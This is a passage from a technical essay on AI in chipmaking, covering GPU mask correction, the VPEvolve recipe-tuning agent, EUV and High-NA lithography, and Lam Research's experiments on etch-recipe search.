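The 2024 figure is a ratio of running times, while the much lower 2026 figure also reflects the cost of the machines. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, of Nvidia and the Belgian research centre imec, give both kinds of figure for the same software. The GPU version ran 57 times faster than the CPU version but cost only 5.7 times less per chip layer, because GPU systems are so expensive. Their comparison used AMD's Milan processors, which date from 2021, so newer CPUs would probably narrow the gap further.

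A chipmaker can also spend the extra speed on a harder calculation. The CPU version corrected the mask only for perfect focus. When the GPU version also corrected for focus errors in both directions, its advantage fell from 57 times to 24. Without machine learning, it fell from 34 times to 14. If the cost per layer rises in proportion to running time, the savings look like this:

| GPU version | Speed relative to CPUs | Layers per dollar relative to CPUs |
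|---|---|---|
| With machine learning, perfect focus only | 57 | 5.7 |
| Without machine learning, perfect focus only | 34 | 3.4 |
| With machine learning, three focus settings | 24 | 2.4 |
| Without machine learning, three focus settings | 14 | 1.4 |

Only the 5.7 figure comes directly from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, and the other cost figures scale it by speed. The 1.4 in the last row is a 40% gain, which falls within TSMC's range. The match could be a coincidence, since Nvidia has not said which calculations TSMC runs or which CPUs it used for comparison. Still, the same software can plausibly run dozens of times faster while being only 40% more cost-effective.

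### How much of the speed-up is machine learning

Most of cuLitho's speedup comes from GPUs and rewritten code, which made the work 34 times faster. Machine learning added a further factor of 1.7, which is less than one of the nearly six doublings in total.

Nvidia had to rewrite almost the whole program because of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by:

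1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Simulating the light takes about half the running time of OPC. Even if it took no time, the program would be only twice as fast. Much of the rest is geometry, such as finding neighbouring shapes and checking their spacing, which is hard to divide among a GPU's thousands of small processors. Nvidia's new methods made the search for neighbours 165 times faster and the mask-rule checks 33 times faster.

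The machine-learning part is a neural network that suggests a starting mask. Nvidia trained it on masks that ordinary OPC had finished in 16 rounds. The network receives the target layout, a simulated image of it and a map of how changes to the mask would affect that image. Ordinary OPC then starts from the suggested mask and needs half as many rounds as usual. Because OPC still refines the mask using the physical simulation, a bad suggestion should mostly add computing time rather than reduce accuracy. The factor of 1.7 excludes the time needed to train the network, but a chipmaker can reuse the network for later chips as long as the OPC model and the type of layout stay the same.

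Imec printed the corrected patterns on real wafers with an EUV machine and compared them with patterns from the CPU version. The depth of focus, the range of focus over which a pattern prints acceptably, rose from 59 to 80 nanometres. The average size error across that range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. At perfect focus the two versions printed about equally well, so the benefit came from correcting for focus errors, which would have taken a prohibitive amount of computing on CPUs.

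Process engineers could use that extra tolerance to raise yield or perhaps to allow tighter patterns. But the tests did not include new design rules, and the layouts covered 22 square millimetres, less than 3% of the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

It is harder to say how much sooner a new node could arrive. In *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*, Singh describes mask computation as a traditional bottleneck in bringing new nodes to market. Many changes to the manufacturing process force engineers to redo OPC, according to Nvidia's 2024 announcement, which could explain the bottleneck. But Singh works for Nvidia, which sells the proposed solution, and neither source gives the number of days involved. Without that number, nobody outside TSMC can convert a 20 to 50% gain into time saved on a node.

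### VPEvolve: an agent that edits correction recipes

OPC software needs a recipe for each layer of a chip. The general settings may take only a few dozen lines, but engineers add thousands or tens of thousands of lines of local rules for particular shapes. They write many of these rules after finding a hotspot, a place where the pattern prints badly. A new rule can interfere with an old one, so they have to test again after every repair.

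*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to an AI agent. The agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open language model, and can use process manuals, tools for examining layouts and Calibre, a commercial lithography program from Siemens. In each trial it changes a general setting, adds a local rule or runs a diagnostic test. Calibre then computes the mask and simulates the print.

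The researchers used 20 small windows of chip layout. Ten came from the polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates, and ten from the lowest layer of metal wiring. The agent had ten trials per window to reduce the largest edge placement error. It could keep a new recipe only if the recipe broke no mask rules, printed no assist features and raised neither the average error nor the process variation band by more than 2%.

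| Method | Gate layer, mean maximum error (nm) | Metal layer, mean maximum error (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| ReAct, the best of six other agents | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve without memory of earlier trials | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

VPEvolve improved all 20 windows by at least 0.1 nanometres, while Bayesian optimization managed this on only six.

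The agent keeps a record of every trial, including those whose recipes it discards. Suppose a new rule repairs the worst hotspot but makes a nearby spot slightly worse than the first one was. The maximum error has gone up, so the agent keeps the old recipe. An agent that looked only at the score might conclude that the rule was useless.

VPEvolve evaluates the original hotspot, the new worst spot and the whole window separately. The language model writes an interpretation of the result, distinguishing an edit that had no effect from one that worked but exposed another problem. It then updates a collection of notes called the Skill Bank. Each note records what an edit did, under which conditions, and which trials support or contradict it. A note can also include up to two proposed experiments, along with a result that would disprove the explanation. Ordinary code checks that the trials cited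 in a note took place. The agent reads the relevant notes before its next edit, and the language model itself never changes.

This memory accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Without it, the agent still achieved about four fifths of the improvement on the gate layer and more than nine tenths on the metal layer. The median error on the gate layer had already fallen to 8.4 nanometres after one trial, when the memory was almost empty. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the manuals, the engineering guidance and the layout tools. Li and colleagues also compared VPEvolve's notes with those of an existing memory system, starting both from the same half-finished recipes. VPEvolve's notes did better on average, by 0.2 nanometres on the gate layer and 0.4 on the metal layer, but differences that small could be due to chance.

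Bayesian optimization could adjust only settings that the researchers had chosen beforehand, so it could not write local rules. Another of their tests suggests that this was not why it did so badly. On ten of the windows, they compared agents that could write local rules with agents that could change only general settings. After four trials, the local rules had gained just 0.05 nanometres on the gate layer and 0.6 on the metal layer, again within the range of chance. A more likely explanation is that Bayesian optimization had only ten trials to discover by experiment what each setting does, while a language model can look it up in the manual. The preselected settings may also have left out useful ones.

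### Would it work in a fab?

VPEvolve shows that a language model can do a skilled process engineering task with few trials, but its numbers would probably not carry over to a leading fab.

The layouts come from FreePDK45, a free design kit for universities that imitates the 45-nanometre processes introduced in the late 2000s. Their scored areas total 0.002 square millimetres. The agent tuned a separate recipe for each window, and its final score was measured on that same window. A production recipe has to work across an entire mask and on layouts that customers have not yet drawn, and a rule that fixes one spot may cause errors elsewhere.

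The starting recipes also left a lot of room for improvement, with maximum errors of around 20 nanometres. The CPU version in the imec tests had a peak error of 4.4 nanometres at perfect focus. The processes are too different for a direct comparison, but engineers at a fab would be unlikely to start with a recipe as rough as VPEvolve's. The agent also measured edge errors only at the ideal focus and dose. On the gate layer, the process variation band widened by 1.6%, close to the permitted limit, so the prints became more accurate at those settings but no more consistent when focus and dose varied.

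A more basic limitation is that no wafers were involved. Calibre simulated the print with a fixed model, which both guided the edits and scored them. If the model were wrong about how a certain corner prints, the agent could find an edit that exploited the error and score well for it. Longer searches and better language models would not solve this, and might find more such errors.

### Calibrating the model on printed wafers

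The model of the optics needs little adjustment, because engineers know the properties of the lens and the light. The resist is much harder to model. Exposure sets off reactions in the film, the products spread while the wafer bakes, and a developer then dissolves part of the film. De Bisschop notes that even the most detailed simulators do not capture all of this correctly. OPC software therefore uses a simpler formula, whose parameters engineers fit to measurements of real wafers.

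Engineers begin with a test mask with hundreds or thousands of different shapes. They print it at several settings of focus and dose, measure the results with a scanning electron microscope, and adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match. They then check the model on shapes that they left out of the fit. In an example from imec's 20-nanometre process, the model predicted 96% of the line ends used for calibration to within the required tolerance, but only 85% of those left out.

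The printing takes under an hour, according to a Semiconductor Digest article about the 45-nanometre generation. Taking many thousands of measurements and removing the bad ones takes longer, and De Bisschop warns that even a few percent of bad data can spoil a model.

Better analysis can reduce this work. De Bisschop reports that a model built from about 150 well-chosen shapes was almost as good as one built from nearly 4,000. AI can also get more information from each microscope image by tracing whole outlines instead of measuring a few widths. In *SegSEM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image model to this task with only 60 annotated images from production. The adapted model's outlines overlapped the correct ones about 13% better than a standard method's did, but the researchers did not test whether this improves OPC.

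The bigger difficulty is that a calibration is valid only for the resist, the films beneath it, the machine settings and the type of mask that engineers used for the test wafers. If any of these changes, the model becomes less accurate or stops working. Engineers developing a new node change them often, so they have to keep printing test wafers. A neural network trained on an old model's predictions will reproduce that model's errors, however fast it runs.

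Researchers can also train AI directly on images of real wafers. *LithoWorld* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a process that had drifted so far that its patterns no longer printed acceptably. The model uses a microscope image to propose a correction to the settings. In 200 tests, it found acceptable settings 88.5% of the time, 2.5 percentage points more often than the best alternative. This approach avoids errors from a simulator, but wafers had to be made and imaged before the model could be trained. The training data consisted of 173 groups of wafer images, each covering a range of focus and exposure.

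Even a carefully calibrated model misses some hotspots. De Bisschop writes that engineers usually find more when they inspect the first wafers printed with a new mask. They then revise the model, the recipe or the layout and repeat the whole mask cycle. With cuLitho they can recompute the mask sooner, but they still have to wait for someone to make it, print with it and measure the result. OPC cannot correct random printing defects, because nobody can predict where they will occur.

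## Printing the pattern: extreme ultraviolet light and the High-NA machine

The lithography machine limits how fine a pattern a fab can print, however well software corrects the mask. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with EUV light. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and has some 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). The newest version, High-NA, costs about $400 million. Lithography may be the best evidence that physics and manufacturing hold back Moore's law, since EUV took 33 years to go from the first images to a product on sale.

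### The finest pattern a machine can print

Engineers describe fineness by half-pitch, the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print is:

half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is the sine of the widest angle at which light reaches the wafer. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else that affects the print, including the mask, the direction of the light and the resist. A value of 0.3 is good for production. With EUV light of 13.5 nanometres, the two kinds of machine reach:

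- at NA 0.33: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12.3 nanometres
- at NA 0.55: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 7.4 nanometres

If a chipmaker could shrink every feature by this ratio in both directions, density would rise by a factor of 2.8, equal to three years of Moore's law at the old pace. In practice the gain is far smaller, because lithography limits only the finest layers and other parts of a transistor cannot shrink as much.

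The formula also limits what better mask software can achieve. For dense lines printed in a single exposure, *k*₁ cannot fall below 0.25, the value that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* uses for the finest possible pattern. Going from 0.3 to 0.25 would make the lines 17% narrower. Chipmakers get around the limit with multipatterning, in which they divide a layer's pattern among two or more masks and print them one after another. Each extra exposure adds processing and another chance of misalignment.

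Extreme ultraviolet light can print finer lines than today's machines do. In *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024), Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues report printing lines with a half-pitch of 5 nanometres at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They crossed beams of ordinary 13.5-nanometre light, a setup equivalent to an NA of about 0.68. But crossed beams produce only regular stripes, not the arbitrary shapes a chip needs.

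A higher NA also makes it harder to keep the image sharp:

depth of focus = *k*₂ × wavelength / NA²

Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 divides the depth of focus by (0.55/0.33)² = 2.8. If *k*₂ is 1, as *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) assumes, the depth of focus falls from 124 to 45 nanometres. Small bumps left by earlier layers can then put part of the pattern out of focus. The resist also has to be thinner to keep the image sharp from top to bottom, but a thinner resist gives less protection during etching and absorbs less light.

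### Counting photons

Light arrives as separate photons, and an EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts. A photon of the 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light that fabs use for coarser layers carries 6.4 electronvolts, so deep ultraviolet light delivers about 14 times as many photons as EUV for the same energy.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, give the average number of photons *N* that reach an area *A* as:

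*N* = *D* × *A* × wavelength / (*h* × *c*)

Here *D* is the dose, the light energy per unit area, *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light. A typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre is about 20 photons per square nanometre, so a square 10 nanometres wide receives about 2,000. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, about 400 photons form the pattern.

Photons arrive independently, so their number varies at random from one square to the next. For an average of *N* photons per square, the typical variation is √*N*, or 1/√*N* of the average. For 400 photons, the variation is 5%.

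Chipmakers care about even small changes in this random variation because a large chip has billions of tiny features. Suppose a contact hole stays closed if it absorbs at least a quarter fewer photons than average. If the average is 400 photons, about 100 holes in every billion would fail. Doubling the dose cuts the typical variation only from 5% to 3.5%, but it makes such a large shortfall about a million times rarer. The threshold of a quarter is illustrative, and real resists improve less because photons are not the only source of randomness.

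Smaller features make the problem worse. A square 6 nanometres wide has 36% of the area of a 10-nanometre one, so at the same dose and absorption it absorbs about 150 photons and the variation rises to 8%. A thinner resist would increase the variation further.

The chemistry of the resist also adds noise. An absorbed photon knocks an electron out of a molecule, and this electron frees others. In most resists, these electrons make certain molecules release acid, which changes the surrounding polymer so that the developer can dissolve it. The electrons and the acid both travel a short distance, which blurs the pattern. The acid-releasing molecules also lie at random positions, and the polymer chains differ in length and composition, as *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) explains.

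### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a higher dose of light, but then each exposure takes longer and the machine prints fewer wafers an hour. The lost output is expensive because each machine costs $200 million or more.

A stronger light source can make up for the lost speed. ASML's first production source, at about 250 watts, allowed about 125 wafers an hour, according to van Gerven's *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (2025). In April 2025 ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts. The company expects its machines to process 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220 now, according to a Reuters report on SemiWiki. Chipmakers can use part of the extra light for higher doses instead of speed. But more power heats the mirrors, the mask and the pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask.

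A resist that absorbed two fifths of the photons instead of one fifth would reduce photon noise as much as doubling the dose, without slowing the machine. Chemists can raise absorption by adding heavy atoms such as iodine or tin. But the resist must also dissolve cleanly, survive etching and blur the pattern very little, and improving one property often harms another. A fab that changes its resist also has to adjust the bake and the etch and recalibrate its mask software.

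Researchers can also try to make the film more uniform. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics* proposes polymers whose building blocks follow an exact sequence, so that the active groups are no longer placed randomly along the chain. This would reduce the chemical noise but not the photon noise.

AI could help chemists search for such molecules, but it needs reliable training data. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) reports that density functional theory, the standard method for calculating how electrons behave in molecules, does not accurately model an iodine-containing resist molecule. An AI model trained on those calculations would learn the same errors. Chemists can train it on laboratory measurements instead, but they have to make and expose each sample.

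### From the first images to production

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began work on EUV lithography in 1984 and presented the first images in 1986, but his audience did not believe him. That year Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government. VerWey quotes a reviewer who objected that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Funding was scarce in these years because few people thought the idea useful.

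Funding became a problem again in the mid-1990s, when the US Department of Energy ended its EUV programme. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it led a group of companies that committed $250 million to EUV work at three national laboratories. That year, an industry panel ranked EUV only fourth among possible successors to existing lithography. ASML joined the group in 1999.

The mirrors were mainly a precision manufacturing problem. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its bumps would be millimetres high, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, says everyone had expected the optics to be the hardest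 part. The German company Zeiss then learned to make the mirrors, and they were no longer a critical problem.

The masks also needed better manufacturing and inspection. An EUV mask is a layered mirror, and a flaw buried in its layers can print on every chip. Some flaws are visible only under EUV light, so mask makers needed new inspection machines. Making defect-free masks was still an unsolved problem in the mid-2000s. Sematech, an American industry consortium, built facilities to develop them.

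Chemists developing resists could run few experiments, because they had to expose samples to EUV light years before a production machine existed, and few places in the world had the equipment to do it. Berkeley Lab built small exposure tools that took their light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. The first, from 2001, could print lines of about 34 nanometres.

Meanwhile, chipmakers found ways to keep using deep ultraviolet light, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

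Van Gerven calls the light source by far the main reason that EUV arrived almost a decade late. ASML's source fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. The source in the first pre-production machine, delivered to Samsung in 2010, produced one watt, while ASML needed 250 watts.

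By 2012 ASML was short of money, so it sold shares to its main customers to fund its research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer, the Californian company that was developing the extreme ultraviolet light source.

Cymer's engineers got stuck at about 80 watts when trying to raise the power of their EUV light source. *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021) describes how they spent around a year going back to basics and collecting new data on a part that isolates the laser from light reflected by the plasma. With that data, they reached 160 watts. They passed 200 with a second change and reached 250 after six months of small engineering adjustments. They found those last six months the hardest, although by then they understood the science.

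The light source also had to sustain its power. TSMC and ASML aimed to print 500 wafers a day for a month. To reach that target, they halved the size of the tin droplets without losing light, so that less tin settled on the mirror that collects the light. High-volume use began in 2018, though Benschop had once predicted 2006, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019.

Today's AI would probably have helped most during the year at 80 watts, by analysing data or suggesting which part to test. Wolff Zatezalo credits the engineer Yezheng Tao with ways of making plasma that few people would have thought of, so good ideas were sometimes scarce. But Benschop says the team always had ideas for tackling the next problem. Both accounts come from ASML's own communications staff, and a company history can't show which good ideas nobody thought of. Even so, it's hard to see how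 better ideas alone could have saved most of the thirteen years. The team still had to build each new source, run it, watch it degrade and build another. Then, according to Benschop, chipmakers needed another node or two to learn to use the machine.

### High-NA: working but expensive

High-NA has gone much more smoothly. ASML shipped the first machine to Intel in late 2023. In 2022 Hofman reported that ASML expected high-volume use in 2025, and Intel reached it about a year after that date. One likely reason is that the optics were the main new problem. High-NA uses the same wavelength as earlier EUV machines, so ASML could keep the tin source and much of what it had learned about vacuum, masks and resists.

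ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (July 2026) reported that Intel was printing some layers of its Panther Lake processors on High-NA machines, with yields that matched those from ordinary EUV. This showed that the new machine can do production work, but the chips are no denser than before, because Intel had qualified both kinds of machine for these layers.

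By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, according to ASML (2026). The figure includes wafers for machine tests and research. The current model can print 175 wafers an hour, so one machine running nonstop could process a million in about eight months.

In May, before either announcement, Nenni (2026) argued in *ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production* that shallow focus, thin resists and unproven reliability made the machine unfit for logic chips. Intel's results have resolved part of these technical concerns, at least for a few layers, but Nenni's economic objection has held up better.

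A High-NA machine costs roughly twice as much as the current EUV generation, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). Dividing price by hourly output gives a rough comparison of machine cost per exposure:

($400 million / 175) / ($200 million / 220) = 2.5

On machine cost alone, one High-NA exposure pays off only if it replaces at least three ordinary ones. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel has cut the number of exposures from three to one in some cases. Fewer exposures also save money on masks and etching, so replacing two may sometimes be enough. The two output figures may be based on different doses, which would change the break-even number somewhat.

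A High-NA machine also prints only half the usual area in one exposure, because its optics shrink the mask pattern more in one direction than the other. A die as large as Jalapeño's would need two exposures, joined with nanometre accuracy.

TSMC has left High-NA out of its nodes through 2029 because it judges that the machine costs too much for the benefit. Kevin Zhang credits TSMC's researchers with getting more out of existing machines. But in September 2026 TSMC committed to using High-NA in volume production from 2030, according to ASML (2026). ASML and TSMC also plan to double the width of the masks from 6 to 12 inches, which would restore the full exposure area. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be ready for production by 2033.

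Memory makers may adopt High-NA sooner. 박 and 황 (2026) report in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* that Samsung and SK hynix aim to use High-NA for memory chips in 2028. They also report ASML's estimate that larger masks could raise the machines' productivity by up to 40%. But mask makers, inspection companies and fabs have to replace equipment built for the old size, so the change will take until 2033.

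### What AI does in and around the machine

AI already helps to run lithography machines, including their control of overlay, which is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. Wafers warp during processing, and the mask expands as it absorbs light, so the machine must keep correcting its aim. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the company's machines have more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, and AI can use their data to predict how the mask will distort as it heats up. ASML also uses AI to set up overlay measurements faster, recognise defects in electron-microscope images and predict which parts will fail. *Our business strategy* gives no figures for how much these uses improve accuracy or output.

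The only large figure ASML gives is for a potential gain in simulation. A surrogate model could cut the time needed to simulate fluid flow in one component of the EUV source from 24 hours to seconds. An engineer could then simulate a hundred designs in minutes instead of more than three months, but would still have to build and test the best ones. If the simulations were accurate, this speed might have saved Cymer some dead ends.

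The best measured result comes from Nvidia's mask-correction software, which runs outside the machine and increased depth of focus in imec's tests. That gain is especially relevant to High-NA, which has little depth of focus, but imec measured it on an ordinary EUV machine.

AI can do less about random defects, which no model can predict, but it can make them easier to count. Counting them is hard when failures are rare. If 100 holes in a billion fail, engineers have to inspect about 100 million holes to expect ten failures. ASML uses machine learning to choose which areas to inspect with its electron microscopes, and better sampling could help engineers compare resists or doses sooner. To lower the failure rate, they still need more photons or a better resist.

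AI has also had little visible effect on repairs and supply. ASML writes that diagnosing faults in newer systems such as EUV still depends heavily on human experts. In 2022, ASML wanted to raise production from 40 to about 60 EUV machines a year, but the main difficulty was that its suppliers could not expand fast enough. AI may help suppliers schedule their work, but they still have to make and polish the mirrors.

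### Could a better idea replace the machine?

A good idea has replaced an expensive lithography programme before. Around 2000, chipmakers expected to move from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light, and the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the change. The new light needed lenses of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is hard to polish. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, proposed keeping the old light and putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allowed a higher NA, which made the 157-nanometre programme unnecessary. A capable AI might find another shortcut.

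*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* proposes a projector with two mirrors instead of six. Each EUV mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light, so six mirrors pass on about 12% and two pass on about 49%. The resist would therefore receive about four times as many photons from the same source. Its lower NA would also make focusing easier, but the printed lines would be coarser, so the finest layers would need more multipatterning.

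The American company xLight wants to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser. An accelerator sends electrons past rows of magnets with alternating poles, which make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. This process uses no tin that could dirty the mirrors, and one accelerator could supply several lithography machines. In *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, Liang (2026) compares this shared supply to a public utility. xLight has presented a roadmap that eventually reaches 3,000 watts, three times ASML's record.

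These are plans, and xLight has yet to show that its source can supply light to a lithography machine day after day. It was trying to raise $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina's *xLight EUV bet* (2026), and it intends to have a prototype in 2028. If it succeeds, chipmakers could use higher doses and would have fewer random defects. They would still need ASML's machines, because xLight replaces only the source.

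Later, xLight hopes to shorten the wavelength to 4.5 nanometres and print lines of about 3.2 nanometres. That would make the shortage of photons much worse. Each photon would carry three times as much energy, and a feature a third as wide would have a ninth of the area, so at the same dose it would receive one twenty-seventh as many photons. The mirrors and resists would also have to change. Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for light of about 6.7 nanometres, which needs new mirror coatings and resist chemistry and has no suppliers yet.

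The product page of Langdao, a Chinese start-up, lists an EUV source that produces more than 15 watts and can run for more than 100 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they may not describe the prototype it exhibited in October. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production is still three to five years away. Like ASML, Langdao makes its light with a laser-produced plasma, a method that researchers have discussed in public for decades. It also knows that the method works, which Cymer's engineers did not. But its listed output is about 6% of what ASML needed for volume production in 2018.

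## Developing a process step: the Lam Research etch experiment and its successors

After lithography, other machines etch the pattern into the film below the resist and deposit new material. A chip needs hundreds of such steps, nearly half of which use a plasma, a gas of charged particles, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a study by the equipment maker Lam Research. Engineers have to find a recipe for each step.

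Much of this work is choosing the next experiment. AI might be able to help, but experiments are expensive, so there are few results to learn from. When Lam tested AI against its own engineers, the AI did much worse until an engineer helped. Language models released since then encode some knowledge of chemistry, which Lam's algorithms lacked.

### Why engineers find recipes by trial

To etch a hole in silicon dioxide, a machine feeds fluorocarbon gases into a vacuum chamber and applies radio-frequency power, which breaks the gases into electrons, ions and reactive fragments called radicals. An electric field drives the ions straight down onto the wafer, while the radicals drift in all directions. At the bottom of the hole, the ions and radicals turn the oxide into gases such as silicon tetrafluoride and carbon monoxide, which a pump removes. Other fragments form a Teflon-like coating that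 protects the mask and the side walls.

If the coating is too thin, the hole bulges sideways and the mask wears away, and if it is too thick, etching stops. Oxygen thins the coating and fluorocarbons thicken it, but pressure, power and temperature also affect it. Etching also slows as the hole gets deeper. As a result, an engineer who corrects one fault often causes another.

Atomic layer deposition builds a film in very thin layers. The machine lets in a gas called a precursor, whose molecules stick to the surface until no free places remain. It pumps out the leftover gas, lets in a second gas that reacts with the first layer, and pumps again. Each reaction stops by itself, so the film can be equally thick on every side of a complicated shape, such as the stacked silicon sheets in an N2 transistor.

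This works only if the gases have enough time to react. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gives the growth in one cycle of a simple process as:

growth = *G* × (1 − e^(−*k*₁*t*₁)) × (1 − e^(−*k*₂*t*₂)) / (1 − e^(−(*k*₁*t*₁ + *k*₂*t*₂)))

*G* is the maximum growth, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the dose times of the two gases, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how fast they react. In a fast process with *k*₁ = 5 and *k*₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of the maximum, one-second doses give 97.5%, and two-second doses give practically all of it. Engineers want the shortest doses that come close to the maximum, because a film may need hundreds of cycles. But the reaction speeds depend on the precursor, its pressure and the reactor, so engineers have to grow and measure films for a new process.

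### The Lam Research game

Keren Kanarik, who led the Lam study, first wanted engineers and algorithms to compete on real wafers. A colleague suggested a simulation, because differences between wafers would have made the results hard to compare, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), an interview with Kanarik.

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They chose eleven settings, including pressure, two power levels, gas flows and temperature. The simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements that all had to be within range. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets. The hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres deep and 190 to 210 nanometres wide at the top, with at least 350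 nanometres of mask left. Its width also had to stay nearly constant from top to bottom.

Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for machine time. A recipe tested alone therefore cost $2,000, while one in a batch of four cost $1,250.

Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes and found that 0.003% met the target. At that rate, a random search would take about 33,000 recipes on average and cost about $33 million in very large batches, or $67 million one recipe at a time. These figures are rough because they are based on only about one successful recipe, but they show why engineers don't search at random.

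Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They typically tested four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices. All of them improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

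The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model estimates how good each untried recipe would be and how uncertain that estimate is. The program picks a recipe with a good estimate, or one whose estimate is so uncertain that the recipe might be good. Lam tested three versions, 100 times each. Every run began with 32 recipes spread randomly over the range of settings, and the program then chose one recipe at a time.

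Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and 11 of those came from the same version. Lam stopped most runs once they had cost more than the expert's total, but let one continue until it succeeded, at a cost of $739,000.

The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. Each new recipe cost $2,000 for the algorithms, while engineers testing four at once paid $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also did not use the pictures of the hole. But the difference in price per recipe does not explain most of the cost gap. The $739,000 run used about 385 recipes if its random start counted as one batch, while the expert needed 84, according to Gu and colleagues. The algorithms had no built-in knowledge of etching, and most of their early recipes were useless.

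### When the expert should stop

Lam then had the expert start developing the recipe and an algorithm finish it. The expert gave the algorithm all the results up to a certain point, along with a narrower range for each setting. Narrowing the ranges raised a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%, or about ninetyfold.

Even so, the three algorithms beat the expert in only 20 to 43% of runs when they took over at the earliest of five handover points. They did best at the third point, where the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including what the expert had already spent. This was just under half of what the expert spent working alone. The total cost rose again when the expert handed over later.

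The cost therefore forms a V when plotted against the amount of expert data. On the left side, each of the expert's experiments helps the algorithm enough to save more than it costs. On the right side, the expert is making small adjustments that cost as much as before but help the algorithm little. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that experience made no visible difference at this stage, and that the engineers seemed to be guessing. An algorithm can adjust all eleven settings together, which is useful when correcting one measurement makes another worse.

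The team found the best handover point only by looking back at the results, and that point varied with the engineer and the algorithm. According to Kanarik, though, a fairly wide range of handover points still saved money. The game did not measure time, but Kanarik guessed that halving the cost would roughly halve the time, since engineers would run about half as many experiments.

Kanarik and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "little data" problem. A chess program can learn from millions of games that cost almost nothing, but process engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes. Eleven settings with ten values each allow 100 billion combinations. The algorithm most needs results from recipes close to the target, but nobody knows at the start which recipes those are.

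Lam's simulator had been tuned to reproduce realistic general trends only qualitatively, and it did not model the aging of the machine. On real wafers, an algorithm would also have to distinguish the effect of a new recipe from random variation. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the approach on real processes with good results, but gave no figures.

### What language models add

The expert's main contribution was knowing where to begin. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about etching and deposition, so one might be able to take over that part.

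Yanguas-Gil, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested this on simulated atomic layer deposition. An AI agent chose dose times, received the growth per cycle and asked for more experiments until it judged the process good enough. The tests ran each combination of five processes and two starting points ten times. The agents used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models, both from 2025.

The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs. They needed 5 to 26 experiments on average, depending on the process and the starting point, about as many as human experts use in published work. An earlier machine-learning method needed almost ten times as many, but it also had to find the pumping times.

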